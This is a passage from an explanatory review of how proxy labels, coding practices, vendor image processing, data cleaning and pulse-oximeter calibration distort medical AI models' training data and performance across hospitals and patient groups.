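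Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoid the bias partly because they don't use past spending as an input. That fits the experiment by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, in which a model that left out past spending and some other inputs identified more high-need patients. But the two populations also differed in how spending related to illness. At the hospital in the 2019 study, Black patients cost 12% more than White patients on average and had 58% more chronic conditions. In the age-matched Medicare sample, Black people cost 7% more and had almost the same number of recorded conditions. Since spending in that sample was roughly in line with recorded illness, an accurate model of spending would probably have passed this test whatever its inputs.

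The Medicare result may reflect a real difference between the populations or a limitation of the records. Rode and Leida could count only conditions that appeared in insurance claims, and they acknowledge that undiagnosed illness could hide a bias. They had no blood tests or blood pressure readings to check for this. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier one, but it suggests that a hospital should measure the gap between spending and need in its own patients, because the gap may differ between populations.

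Two recent reviews accept the original account. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a main example in recommendations that drew on input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an established finding. Neither adds new data on the algorithm.

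### Diagnosis codes and laboratory values at two children's hospitals

A comparison between hospitals can show whether the same illness leads to the same label. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, known as SickKids, with Stanford's children's hospital in California. They used 59,298 admissions from SickKids and 24,639 from Stanford, all between June 2018 and August 2022. The median age was six at both hospitals, and the proportions of boys and girls were similar. (They also described 159,985 adult admissions at Stanford.)

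The study covered seven conditions that a laboratory value can define, such as hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood). An admission received a laboratory label if any result crossed a threshold, and a diagnosis label if it had at least one relevant code. The table uses the study's thresholds for mild or worse illness, which were the same at both hospitals.

| Condition | Abnormal result, SickKids | Abnormal result, Stanford | Code, SickKids | Code, Stanford | Odds ratio for a code |
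|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutropenia (few infection-fighting white cells) | 8.2% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Hyponatraemia (low sodium) | 10.4% | 22.9% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
| Hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) | 6.5% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| Anaemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7 |
| Thrombocytopenia (few platelets) | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.1 |
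| Hyperkalaemia (high potassium) | 5.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18.4 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each odds ratio in the table divides the odds of a code at Stanford by the odds at SickKids, after allowing for age and for repeat admissions of the same child. The ratios run from 2.2 to 18.4 for codes, but only from 0.9 to 2.6 for abnormal results. Stanford's patients had more abnormal results for most conditions, but not nearly enough to explain the difference in codes.

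Severe cases also went uncoded. At SickKids, 810 admissions had severe hyperkalaemia, but only 38 had a code for hyperkalaemia of any severity. Even if all 38 were severe cases, more than 95% of the severe cases had no code. Stanford had 588 severe cases and 353 codes, so at most about 60% of its severe cases were coded.

Averaged over conditions, severity levels and patient groups, the codes had a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.21. Sensitivity and kappa were lower at SickKids than at Stanford's children's hospital.

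Guo and colleagues suggest that Canadian and American coding practices may differ. They add that the hospitals' record systems, and the way each hospital converted its records into a research database, may have contributed. The cause matters because a developer could recover codes lost in the conversion but not codes that nobody entered.

### A model trained on one hospital's codes and scored on the other's

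Guo and colleagues didn't train a model, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how far off one could be at another hospital. Stanford had 55 admissions with a thrombocytopenia code for every 100 with a low platelet count. SickKids had 7,061 admissions with a low count, so a model that had learned Stanford's coding rate would predict about 3,900 coded admissions there, compared with the actual 192.

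An analyst at SickKids would conclude that the model overestimated risk about twentyfold. If the model flagged 1,000 children who all had low platelets, at least 808 would count as false alarms. Scaling the predictions down to match the local codes would leave almost no child above a decision threshold chosen at Stanford. Conversely, a model trained on the SickKids codes would appear to miss most of Stanford's cases.

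The effect on the AUC depends on which children get a code. Random omissions would do little harm to the ranking of patients, but figures for individual hospital units suggest that the omissions at SickKids were not random. At Stanford, units with more abnormal results also tended to have more codes, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 for the seven conditions. At SickKids, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36. Chance could explain some of the low values, since some conditions had very few codes, but the correlation for anaemia was only 0.36 despite 974 coded admissions. A model trained on such labels may learn which units tend to record a diagnosis.

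Codes cause a different problem when a model uses them as inputs. Suppose that every admission with a thrombocytopenia code really had a low platelet count. The absence of a code would then lower the chance of a low count from 15.6% to 7.6% at Stanford, but only from 11.9% to 11.6% at SickKids. A model trained at Stanford would therefore give a missing code too much weight as evidence against a low count when used at SickKids.

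### Conditions that no laboratory value defines

For many diagnoses, researchers have to check a code against the rest of the medical record. *Utility of medical record diagnostic codes* (2020) tested whether codes could identify children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or learning disabilities. The codes were usable for ADHD, although the records missed some cases and some coded diagnoses had no other support in the chart. Machine learning did no better at finding ADHD than a search for a single family of codes. The codes were not usable for learning disabilities, so a good result for one diagnosis doesn't show that codes will work for another, even in the same kind of record.

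Other datasets have no recorded diagnosis for most patients. *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach* (2025) describes models that infer diseases from Swiss insurance claims. Diagnosis codes existed only for people who had stayed in hospital, so the developers could train and test the models only on them. Hospital patients tend to be more severely ill, and the link between a disease and the care people use may differ in the rest of the population. Coding practices also varied between hospitals. Hospitals were required to code only diseases that affected the inpatient treatment, so a chronic disease treated by a family doctor could go uncoded during a hospital stay.

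### Gaps in the better measurement

Laboratory values also have a selection problem, because doctors decide whom to test. SickKids ran fewer tests per inpatient day than Stanford for all seven conditions, and a child who isn't tested can't have an abnormal result recorded. Some of the difference in abnormal results between the hospitals may therefore come from how often they tested. If SickKids missed cases this way, its codes captured an even smaller share of the true cases than the table shows.

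Testing also varies between patients within a hospital. El Mir and colleagues describe an analysis of almost 25,000 patients in an American intensive care database. After adjustment for severity and other illnesses, staff measured blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients. They also measured it 8% more often in patients who spoke English than in those who didn't. More frequent testing detects more episodes of low blood sugar. If each test independently has a 5% chance of catching an episode, ten tests will catch at least one in 40% of patients, and eleven will in 43%. A label based on these tests would therefore differ slightly between groups that were equally ill.

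The same caution applies to the blood tests in the spending study, though the direction of any error is unclear. The comparison would exaggerate the gap if doctors tested Black patients only when they looked particularly ill, and understate it if the sickest Black patients rarely saw a doctor.

Hospitals can define "abnormal" differently too. Guo and colleagues also labelled results by each hospital's own reference range, the span of values its laboratory treats as normal. Under these labels, hyperkalaemia was more common at SickKids (9.2% of admissions) than at Stanford (6.5%), whereas under the shared threshold in the table it was more common at Stanford. The order reversed in the same way for thrombocytopenia. Developers who give a model "high", "normal" and "low" instead of the numbers build this difference into its inputs.

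Even a large gap between a proxy and a good reference measurement doesn't prove that a model will fail at a new site, since the proxy may miss the same kinds of cases at both hospitals. SickKids and Stanford code very differently, but a model trained on Stanford's codes might still rank SickKids patients correctly by their laboratory values. Testing this would require running the model at SickKids and comparing its predictions with those values.

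### When a rough proxy may be good enough

Optum's defence has some merit, because an insurer planning next year's budget needs to predict spending, and the model did so accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of label reasonable, since care management programmes aim partly to reduce costs. They note that the Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms.

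Ranking patients by predicted cost also finds many who are ill. In the retraining experiment, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted spending had 10.5% of all the chronic conditions. The model trained on total spending was about as good at finding avoidable spending as the one trained on chronic conditions, so a hospital that wanted only to prevent expensive emergencies would gain little by switching between those two labels. It would do better with avoidable spending as the label, which would also raise the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

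The defence is much weaker when a hospital uses the score to decide who needs help most. The programme has few places, so the errors that matter are near the cut-off, where the spending label favoured White patients over sicker Black patients. High average accuracy doesn't rule out this bias.

A researcher who wants only patients who really have a condition, and doesn't mind missing others, might still be able to use diagnosis codes with low sensitivity. But if the condition affects 10% of patients, only about 58% of coded patients would have it, given the average sensitivity and high average specificity that Guo and colleagues found. Some of the rest would have a milder form, because the averages include comparisons of codes with severe illness. Whether those patients belong in the group depends on what the researcher wants to study.

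## Experiments on how image processing changes model output

Researchers can test directly whether image processing affects a model's output by processing one raw image in two ways and running the model on both versions. The patient, the machine and the moment of the scan are the same, so any difference in the output must come from the processing. But this test requires raw images, which most archives lack, so many researchers have had to use comparisons in which other things also change.

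| Comparison | What may change besides the processing |
|---|---|
| One raw image, processed in two ways | Nothing |
| One person, scanned on two machines | Detector, scan settings, positioning, and the person's condition if time passes between scans |
| Different patients, on machines from different manufacturers | All of these, and the patients themselves |

When a study trains a model on one manufacturer's images and tests it on another's, the two sets of images usually come from different patients. Such a study can show how much accuracy a hospital might lose on its own machines, but not how much of that loss comes from image processing.

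### One mammogram in two versions

Verboom and colleagues had 2,821 mammograms in both raw and processed form, from Hologic, IMS Giotto, Siemens and GE machines. They trained a network to label every pixel as background, breast or chest muscle, which many programs need to do before they can measure anything in the breast. Scientists corrected computer-drawn outlines by hand on the processed images, then copied them to the raw ones. The same outlines were correct for both versions because processing doesn't move anything within the image.

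The team scored the network with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the network's region and the correct region, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 68, the score is 0.68.

The team first trained the network only on processed digital images and some digitised X-ray films. They then added 2,090 raw images to the training data and trained the network again. The table gives the average scores on 406 pairs held out from training.

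| Manufacturer | Processed images, first network | Raw images, first network | Raw images, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| IMS Giotto | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Siemens | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| GE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The first network did badly at outlining the breast on most manufacturers' raw images, even though this is one of the easier tasks in mammography. Its training had included random changes in contrast and brightness, which developers use to make a network less sensitive to such differences, but these changes didn't prevent the failure. Adding raw images to the training data solved most of the problem, with no clear loss of accuracy on processed images.

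A hospital is unlikely to switch from processed to raw images without noticing, so the drop to 0.68 probably exaggerates what a software upgrade would do. Verboom and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to that situation. They left out one of their eight datasets at a time, trained on the processed images in the others, and tested on the one they had left out. For digital mammograms, the average score on the unfamiliar dataset ranged from 0.07 below the score on the familiar ones to 0.02 above it. IMS Giotto images gave the largest drop, followed by GE. (Two of the datasets came from Siemens machines, so leaving out either one didn't make Siemens unfamiliar.)

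A network trained on several manufacturers' images can therefore often outline a breast on a new manufacturer's. This is only weak evidence that a network could also detect cancer on those images, because a speck of calcium or the edge of a small tumour takes up few pixels, and sharpening and smoothing affect exactly this sort of detail. Verboom and colleagues warn that a good Dice score doesn't guarantee that later steps of an analysis will work.

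### Density models moved between manufacturers

The breast-density networks that Hickman and colleagues trained were much less robust. Their study used processed mammograms from 10,156 women. They trained one network on Hologic images, another on GE images, and a third on equal numbers of Hologic, GE and Siemens images, with 2,169 women in each training set.

The Hologic network had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images and 0.90 on Siemens images, but only 0.56 on GE images, which is barely better than chance. The GE network had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images, but only 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two manufacturers.

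Chance variation in training can't explain gaps this large. The researchers trained five more Hologic networks, each on a separate group of women, and all five had AUCs between 0.974 and 0.982 on the same Hologic test images.

The mixed network performed best overall. Hickman and colleagues estimated a 75% probability that it was better than the Hologic network across all the test sets, and a 96% probability that it was better than the GE network. On Hologic images it did about as well as the Hologic network, even though only a third of its training images came from Hologic machines. But on GE images it was significantly worse than the network trained only on GE images.

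The results don't show that processing caused the failures. The Hologic and Siemens machines both had amorphous selenium detectors with 70-micrometre pixels, while the GE machines had a different kind of detector with 100-micrometre pixels. The Hologic network worked fairly well on Siemens images and failed on GE ones, as one would expect if the detector were the main cause. The patients also differed. Women with Siemens images were about two years older on average, and had thinner and denser breasts. Hickman and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of detector and processing, and suggest repeating the experiment with "for processing" images.

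Hickman and colleagues also cite a study by de Vries that used a single model of mammography machine. The software version affected how many women an AI system recalled, and each version needed its own threshold. Because the type of machine was the same throughout, software is a much likelier explanation for these differences than for those between manufacturers. Hickman and colleagues also cite a study by Zanca and others in which image processing affected how well radiologists found specks of calcium, but judge the effect on people to be smaller than the effect on AI.

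### Density measured from raw images

Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues (2025), in *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images*, report a result that suggests vendor processing isn't the only difference between manufacturers. They ran Volpara's density software on raw ("for processing") images, which should be free of differences caused by vendor processing. The images came from 2,858 examinations in the Flemish breast screening programme, at three centres within 50 kilometres of one another.

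| | Siemens | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,083 | 531 | 244 |
| Women in the densest of four classes | 13.4% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Density exceeded by 10% of women | 16.1% | 13.6% | 13.8% |

If the programme offered extra scans to every woman with a density above 13.6%, it would select 10% of the women scanned on GE machines but, judging by the study's other percentiles, about one in six of those scanned on Siemens machines.

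Wagner and colleagues doubt that the detector or the X-ray beam explains the difference. Siemens and Hologic use similar detector and beam technology, yet their readings differed, while those from GE and Hologic did not differ significantly. Volpara states that its software gives the same result on any device. The corrections that each manufacturer makes before saving a "for processing" image are one possible cause, but the study didn't test this.

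The comparison is also weak because each machine imaged different women. Wagner and colleagues assume that the three groups had similar breasts, citing the short distances between the centres and evidence that density changes little after the age of 50. Statistical tests show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out a real difference between the women. The British data of Hickman and colleagues show the same pattern. The threshold for the densest quarter of women was 11.5% on Siemens machines, 9.4% on Hologic and 9.1% on GE. But the British women with Siemens images also had thinner breasts, which may explain the higher threshold. Separating the effect of the machine from differences between the women would require scanning the same women on two machines.

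Raw data therefore do not fully solve the problem. A raw image avoids display processing and any later upgrade to it, but it still depends on the detector and on whatever corrections the manufacturer has already made.

The Flemish result may also matter for the British networks, whose labels came from Volpara too. If Volpara's readings are too high on Siemens images, a single cut-off of 9.37% labels too many women with Siemens images as having dense breasts. A network trained on these labels would learn the same error, and testing it against Volpara would not reveal this.

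### CT: reconstruction kernels and learned denoising

A CT scanner measures how much an X-ray beam weakens along many lines through the body, and software has to calculate an image from these measurements. CT therefore has no unprocessed image that a model could use instead.

The traditional method is filtered back projection. The software filters each set of measurements and then spreads it back across the image along the lines it came from. Without the filter, the image would be blurred. The filter is called the *reconstruction kernel*. A sharp kernel keeps fine detail but amplifies noise, and a soft kernel reduces both.

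As a simplified example, suppose a program looks for lung nodules by counting every pixel with a CT number above −300 as solid tissue. CT numbers express how strongly tissue weakens the beam, and in this example lung has a value of −800 and a nodule has a value of 0. Switching to a softer kernel is roughly equivalent to replacing each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A nodule one pixel wide then drops from 0 to −400, and the program misses it. A nodule five pixels wide keeps its measured width, because its outermost pixels drop only to −200.

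The same averaging reduces random noise by 39%. This can affect *radiomics*, which uses measurements of size, shape and texture in an image to predict, for example, whether a nodule is cancer. A model that assigns higher risk to uneven texture could give a lower risk after a change of kernel, even if the nodule is the same.

Newer scanners also offer iterative reconstruction, which *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) describes as smoothing likely noise while trying to preserve edges. In the method's most elaborate form, the software guesses the image, simulates the measurements the guess would produce, compares them with the real ones, and adjusts the guess. It also penalises implausible images, such as those with speckles in uniform tissue. If the penalty is too strong, small structures may disappear.

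In learned reconstruction, a neural network trained on examples turns noisy data into a cleaner image. Hospitals can then use lower doses of radiation, but the network fits the image to patterns learned from its training data. At very low doses or strong settings, according to Qurashi, it may suppress subtle findings or create structures that don't exist. It can also change radiomic measurements and the performance of any AI model later applied to the image.

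The size of these effects is hard to state in general. Qurashi notes that results vary with the algorithm, its strength setting, the dose, the scanner and the diagnostic task. Two hospitals with identical scanners could therefore give a nodule model quite different images. Qurashi also notes that evidence on diagnostic accuracy is limited and often comes from one centre or one vendor. CT is well suited to paired experiments because software can reconstruct the same measurements with two kernels, without giving the patient a second radiation dose.

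### MRI: test scores that hidden processing inflates

In MRI, hidden processing can mislead developers before a model reaches a hospital. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with software that shortens scans.

An MRI scanner fills in a grid called *k-space*, which records how much of each spatial pattern the image contains, with broad shapes near the centre and fine detail towards the edges. A calculation called the inverse Fourier transform turns the grid into an image. Since measuring the whole grid takes a long time, developers write software that reconstructs the image from part of it. To test this software, they take a complete grid, discard most of it, and compare the reconstruction with the image from the complete grid.

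Raw k-space data are scarce because, as *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* explains, MRI scans are slow and expensive. Public databases contain many more finished images, so some researchers convert these back into k-space and treat the result as raw data. Shimron and colleagues trace what then goes wrong:

1. Before making the image, the scanner's software surrounds the measured grid with zeros, which produces an image with more pixels. Many commercial scanners double the size in this way by default.
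2. The software combines the signals from several receiver coils into one image, and discards part of the information in them.
3. A researcher downloads the image and converts it back into k-space. The real measurements are now in the middle of a larger grid. The outer part, which held only zeros, has filled up with artificial values from the combining step, so the grid looks complete.
4. To simulate a fast scan, the researcher keeps 17% of the grid, with more points near the centre than near the edges. This is a common choice in such experiments.
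5. Because the real measurements are all near the centre, the researcher has in fact kept 24% of them, or 38% if the sampling favours the centre more strongly.

The reported reduction in measurements is sixfold, but the true reduction is between 2.6-fold and 4.1-fold. The software therefore has more real data to work from, which makes its task easier and improves its scores.

To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues processed raw data from knee scans themselves. They tested a neural network and two older reconstruction methods, training or tuning each one separately for every version of the data. Padding the data with zeros to double the grid reduced the measured error by 26% to 42%. In one comparison, the neural network's error fell from 0.0114 to 0.0068, although the method itself had not improved.

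Image compression has a similar effect. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, and the simpler image that remains is easier to reconstruct. At the default JPEG setting, the neural network's measured error was 30% lower than without compression, though the two reconstructions looked much the same. At a far stronger setting, the images looked worse, yet the error fell by 15% to 67%, depending on the method and on how much of k-space the researchers had kept.

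The error score improves because the reference image has gone through the same processing as the test data. The reference image is in effect a proxy label for an unprocessed image that the database doesn't contain.

The problem would appear when a hospital used the software on a real scan. When Shimron and colleagues tested networks trained on the enlarged grids on data without the added zeros, performance dropped by up to 47%. The images were blurrier, and some fine details in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, were barely visible. The statistical tests used only 122 image slices from seven people, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the measured error fell with more padding for all three methods, and the explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to knees.

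Some researchers reply that processed data are good enough for comparing methods. Shimron and colleagues agree that this is sometimes useful, but point out that readers also compare speeds across papers. A team using processed data might claim a tenfold reduction in scan time when the real reduction is twofold. A team that worked carefully with raw data could then struggle to publish an honest result.

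Shimron and colleagues advise researchers to inspect k-space for signs of added zeros, crop out any zeros they find, and report every processing step. *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook* lists nine typical steps between the raw data and the published image, and recommends releasing the complete code with its software versions. *Deep-learning-based image reconstruction with limited data* proposes generating synthetic raw data with deep learning. This could ease the shortage of raw data, but only a test on real raw data would show whether the synthetic data had introduced its own bias.

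### The same person on different MRI scanners

Researchers have also scanned the same volunteers on different scanners. *DSMRI* (Kushol, Wilman and colleagues, 2023) describes one such study, by Tian and others, in which the scanner's manufacturer had the largest effect on the measured volume of grey matter in the brain, followed by the scanner model. This design rules out differences between patients, but it can't separate the effects of a manufacturer's software from those of its hardware.

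Some of the variation probably arises before any image processing. Kushol and colleagues cite an experiment by Panman and others, who switched between eight-channel and 32-channel head coils and kept all other settings the same. That change alone could considerably alter the results of later analyses.

Another study they cite, by Lee and others, measured changes in people's brain volume between visits. Switching to another manufacturer's scanner distorted the measurements more than an upgrade from the same manufacturer did. A hospital tracking brain shrinkage in a patient with dementia could mistake this distortion for a change in the disease.

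### Retinal scans: a tissue map between scanner and classifier

Most image classifiers predict a diagnosis directly from pixels, so anything peculiar to the scanner can affect the result. De Fauw and colleagues (2018) built a two-step system for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. One network turns the scan into a map that labels each point with a tissue type. A second network receives only the map and suggests a diagnosis and how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist. A correct map should look the same whichever scanner took the picture.

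This is the retinal system that Lasko and colleagues cite. Its error rate on a second type of scanner fell from 46% to 3% after its developers retrained only the mapping network. Since the classifier stayed the same, nearly all of the extra errors must have come from faulty maps. The final error rate is lower than the 5.5% on the original scanner, but this may only mean that the patients in the second test were easier to classify.

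The design makes it easier to adapt a model to new equipment. Developers need people to outline tissue on some scans from the new machine, but they don't need the patients' diagnoses. A doctor can also check whether the map makes sense. But outlining tissue by hand is slow, and the classifier can't use any sign of disease that the map leaves out.

Later work on OCT has taken both routes. *Disease classification of macular Optical Coherence Tomography scans using deep learning software* (2019) describes classifiers trained directly on scans from several manufacturers, all first adjusted to the same size and brightness range. *Towards Label-Free 3D Segmentation of Optical Coherence Tomography Images* (2020) focuses on the mapping step. Its developers trained separate networks on enhanced scans from three device types and tested each network on all three.

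Making tissue maps that are reliable on any scanner is still difficult. Ndipenoch, Miron and colleagues (2023), in *nnUNet_RASPP for Retinal OCT Fluid Detection, Segmentation and Generalisation*, used images from three manufacturers and said it was unclear whether deep learning's success would carry over from one to another. Sundberg, Zhao and Nasseri (2026), in *Automated 2D and 3D Segmentation of AMD and DME Lesions in OCT*, observe that most researchers still test their networks only on the kind of data they trained on. Their own networks measured the size of retinal lesions accurately on such data, with correlations above 0.97, but followed clinical measurements less closely on other data. Using a tissue map confines much of the problem to one step, where people can see and correct errors, but each new scanner may still require more labelled scans.

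### When researchers do the processing

Researchers also transform data themselves, usually to clean them. In *Beyond the Model*, an October 2026 preprint, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues tested eleven cleaning rules on intensive care patients' vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Cleaning these data raises much the same problem as processing images, because it changes what a model learns from.

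Some of the rules are sensible. Heart rates in one database went as high as 9,999,999 beats per minute. Deleting 507 impossible values, out of more than 1.1 million, lowered the average from 98.6 to 90 but did not change the median of 86.

Other rules exclude patients entirely. One removes anyone missing at least 10% of their data from the first 24 hours. A complete record has seven vital signs for each hour, or 168 entries. A patient who spends three hours in an operating theatre, away from the unit's monitors, loses 21 entries, or 12.5%, and is excluded. Subedar and colleagues think that patients with such gaps are often the sicker ones. A hospital using the model would still have to treat these patients, but the model would not have been trained on anyone like them.

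The preprint contradicts itself about how this affects predictions of death. One passage says that deleting patients makes those who died look more like those who survived, which harms the predictions. Another says that the 10% rule pushes the two groups apart and improves the scores. The study is therefore poor evidence of the direction of the effect, but better evidence that the rule changes the task, since average vital signs moved in opposite directions in the two groups. If two teams clean the same database differently, a difference between their models' scores may come from the cleaning.

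### Harmonisation, mixed training or raw images

*Harmonisation* means adjusting images or measurements so that those from different machines become comparable. Wagner and colleagues propose a simple form of it for breast density that does not require retraining a model or changing an image. To select the 10% of women with the densest breasts, a screening programme would set a separate density cut-off for each manufacturer, such as 16.1% for Siemens and 13.6% for GE.

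The method works only if the women on each type of machine are alike. If those at the Siemens centre really did have denser breasts, some of them would miss a scan they should have had because of the higher cut-off. Setting the cut-offs accurately also takes many examinations. With 244 women on the Hologic machine, the 95% confidence interval for its cut-off ran from 11.1% to 17.1%.

Matching percentiles also keeps the patients on each machine in the same order, so it would not improve the Hologic network's AUC of 0.56 on GE images.

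More ambitious methods alter the images, but may leave traces of the scanner. Kushol and colleagues describe work by Glocker and others, who prepared brain scans from several sites with advanced software and found that a classifier could still identify the scanner with very high accuracy. If most patients scanned on one machine had dementia, a diagnostic model could still learn to associate that machine with the disease, although the finding doesn't mean that such a model would fail on these images.

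Mixed-vendor training works with the processed images hospitals already keep, and it produced Hickman and colleagues' best overall network. However, it requires labelled images from every manufacturer, and they had too few from Siemens to train a network on those alone. Their images dated from 2012 to 2015, so even the mixed network's training data included no images from more recent equipment and software. The results on GE images suggest that a hospital whose machines all come from one manufacturer might do better with a model trained for that manufacturer.

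Lauritzen and colleagues got some of the benefit of mixed training from a single manufacturer's images. They processed each raw mammogram from Siemens machines in Denmark in several styles, which they call flavours, by varying the brightness curve, correcting for the thinner tissue near the skin, and enhancing the contrast. They then trained a model on these images to predict a woman's risk of breast cancer. In 66,607 Danish women with artificially processed images, the model's AUCs were 0.71 for cancers found between screening rounds and 0.65 for those found at least two years later. Its AUCs did not differ in 25,706 Dutch women whose images Hologic's own software had processed.

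This is encouraging because only the developer needs raw images, and the hospital can keep using processed ones. But the Danish and Dutch women were different people, so the AUCs could be similar even if the change in processing reduced performance somewhat. AUCs also don't show whether the same decision threshold would have worked in both countries.

Using raw data as input protects a model from changes in display processing, including future upgrades. However, the hospital has to pay to store the raw data, and the developer can't use most of the old images in archives. Detectors still differ, so a raw-data model may also need training on images from several manufacturers. Verboom and colleagues' second network worked on both raw and processed images, so developers may not always have to choose between them. Working on both may be harder for cancer detection, which depends on small details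 that the processing can change.

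## Pulse oximeters and wearable devices

A pulse oximeter, or finger clip, usually outputs only a percentage called SpO₂, whereas a mammography machine can supply a raw image on request. SpO₂ is a proxy for SaO₂, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. The reference method for measuring SaO₂ is to analyse a sample of arterial blood with a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter. SpO₂ also depends on vendor processing, because each manufacturer calculates it with undisclosed software. Both problems affect the input of a model that uses SpO₂ and the label of a model trained to predict low SpO₂.

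### From two lights to a percentage

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger, and haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Most of the signal at the detector is steady, because skin, bone and still tissue absorb the same amount of light all the time. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger and adds a small ripple. *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* calls the steady part DC and the ripple AC, and gives the quantity that the device calculates from them, the *ratio of ratios*:

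R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

Suppose the red signal has a steady level of 50,000 units and a ripple of 720, and the infrared signal has a steady level of 60,000 and a ripple of 1,200. The ripples are 1.44% and 2% of their steady levels, so R, the ratio of the two percentages, is 0.72.

Dividing by the steady level is meant to cancel the effect of skin colour. If pigment blocks half the red light, the 720 and the 50,000 both halve and R stays the same. The cancellation is imperfect, probably in part because the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the width of this band affected the oximeter's bias.

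Manufacturers measure R and arterial oxygen saturation in healthy volunteers, then fit a curve that converts R into a percentage. They need this curve because simple optical theory doesn't account for the way tissue scatters light. According to *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation*, each manufacturer has its own curve, based on its own volunteers. The bench-test paper adds that these curves are not public.

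*A comparative study of accuracy in major adaptive filters* gives two formulas that can serve as illustrations. One is a common textbook line, and the other comes from sample code by the chip maker Maxim:

SpO₂ = 110 − 25R

SpO₂ = −45.06R² + 30.354R + 94.845

For the finger in the example, the first formula gives 92% and the second gives 93%. Under a protocol that sends patients to hospital at 92% or below, this patient would go only if the device used the first formula. At an R of 1, the first formula gives 85% and the second gives 80%, so adding a fixed number wouldn't convert one device's readings into the other's.

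The software also averages readings over several seconds to steady the display. If a sleeping patient's saturation falls from 96% to 88% for six seconds and then recovers, a simple four-second average reaches 88%, but a 16-second average falls only to 93%. A hospital record that stores only the displayed number doesn't show which averaging time the device used.

### Readings checked against arterial blood

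A 2020 letter by Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, gives the letter's main result that, among patients whose oximeter read 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients had a true saturation below 88%, compared with 3.6% of White patients. Doctors use the term *occult hypoxaemia* for low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses.

Retrospective studies like this one take both measurements from old records. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a 2024 systematic review, notes that the delay between the measurements varied in such studies, and rated 28 of 44 studies of all designs as at high risk of bias. A delay adds error, but it would create a gap between Black and White patients only if it affected them differently. Race is also a rough proxy for skin tone, so the figures can't show how the error changes with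 pigment.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, avoided both weaknesses. They studied 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units, using five models of fingertip oximeter that the NHS had supplied to covid-19 patients at home. Staff put two of the devices on one of each patient's hands, noted the readings, and immediately took a routine arterial sample. This produced 11,018 pairs of measurements. The team also measured skin colour on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, and chose patients so that darker skin tones were well represented.

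At the same true saturation, the devices read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher on average for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. This small difference had a large effect on the number of missed cases. The NHS scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. The table shows how often the oximeter read above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or less.

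| Share of low saturations missed | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure among the five devices | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Highest figure among the five devices | 26.9% | 62.2% |

The choice of device could matter more than skin tone. The worst device was more likely to miss a patient with light skin than the best device was to miss a patient with dark skin. A hospital that changes its oximeter supplier may therefore change what a reading of 94% means for every patient.

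A small shift can have such a large effect because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose an oximeter is used on patients with a true saturation of 91%, and its readings are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. About 12% of the readings will be above 94%. If the readings are also one point too high on average, that share rises to 21%.

This barely affects the standard accuracy measure that manufacturers report, the *accuracy root mean square*, which is the square root of the average squared error. In the example, it rises only from 2.5 to 2.7 points, still under the usual limit of 3. Martin and colleagues found the same in their data, where random error made up most of the measure and obscured the differences by skin tone.

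Their results also suggest that the effect of dark skin on oximeter accuracy depends on the saturation range. All five devices read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. At high saturations, the upward shift in patients with dark skin brought readings closer to the truth, and these patients had fewer false alarms. The harm occurred at low saturations, where the devices already read too high. The AUC for separating low from normal saturations also tended to fall as skin got darker, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

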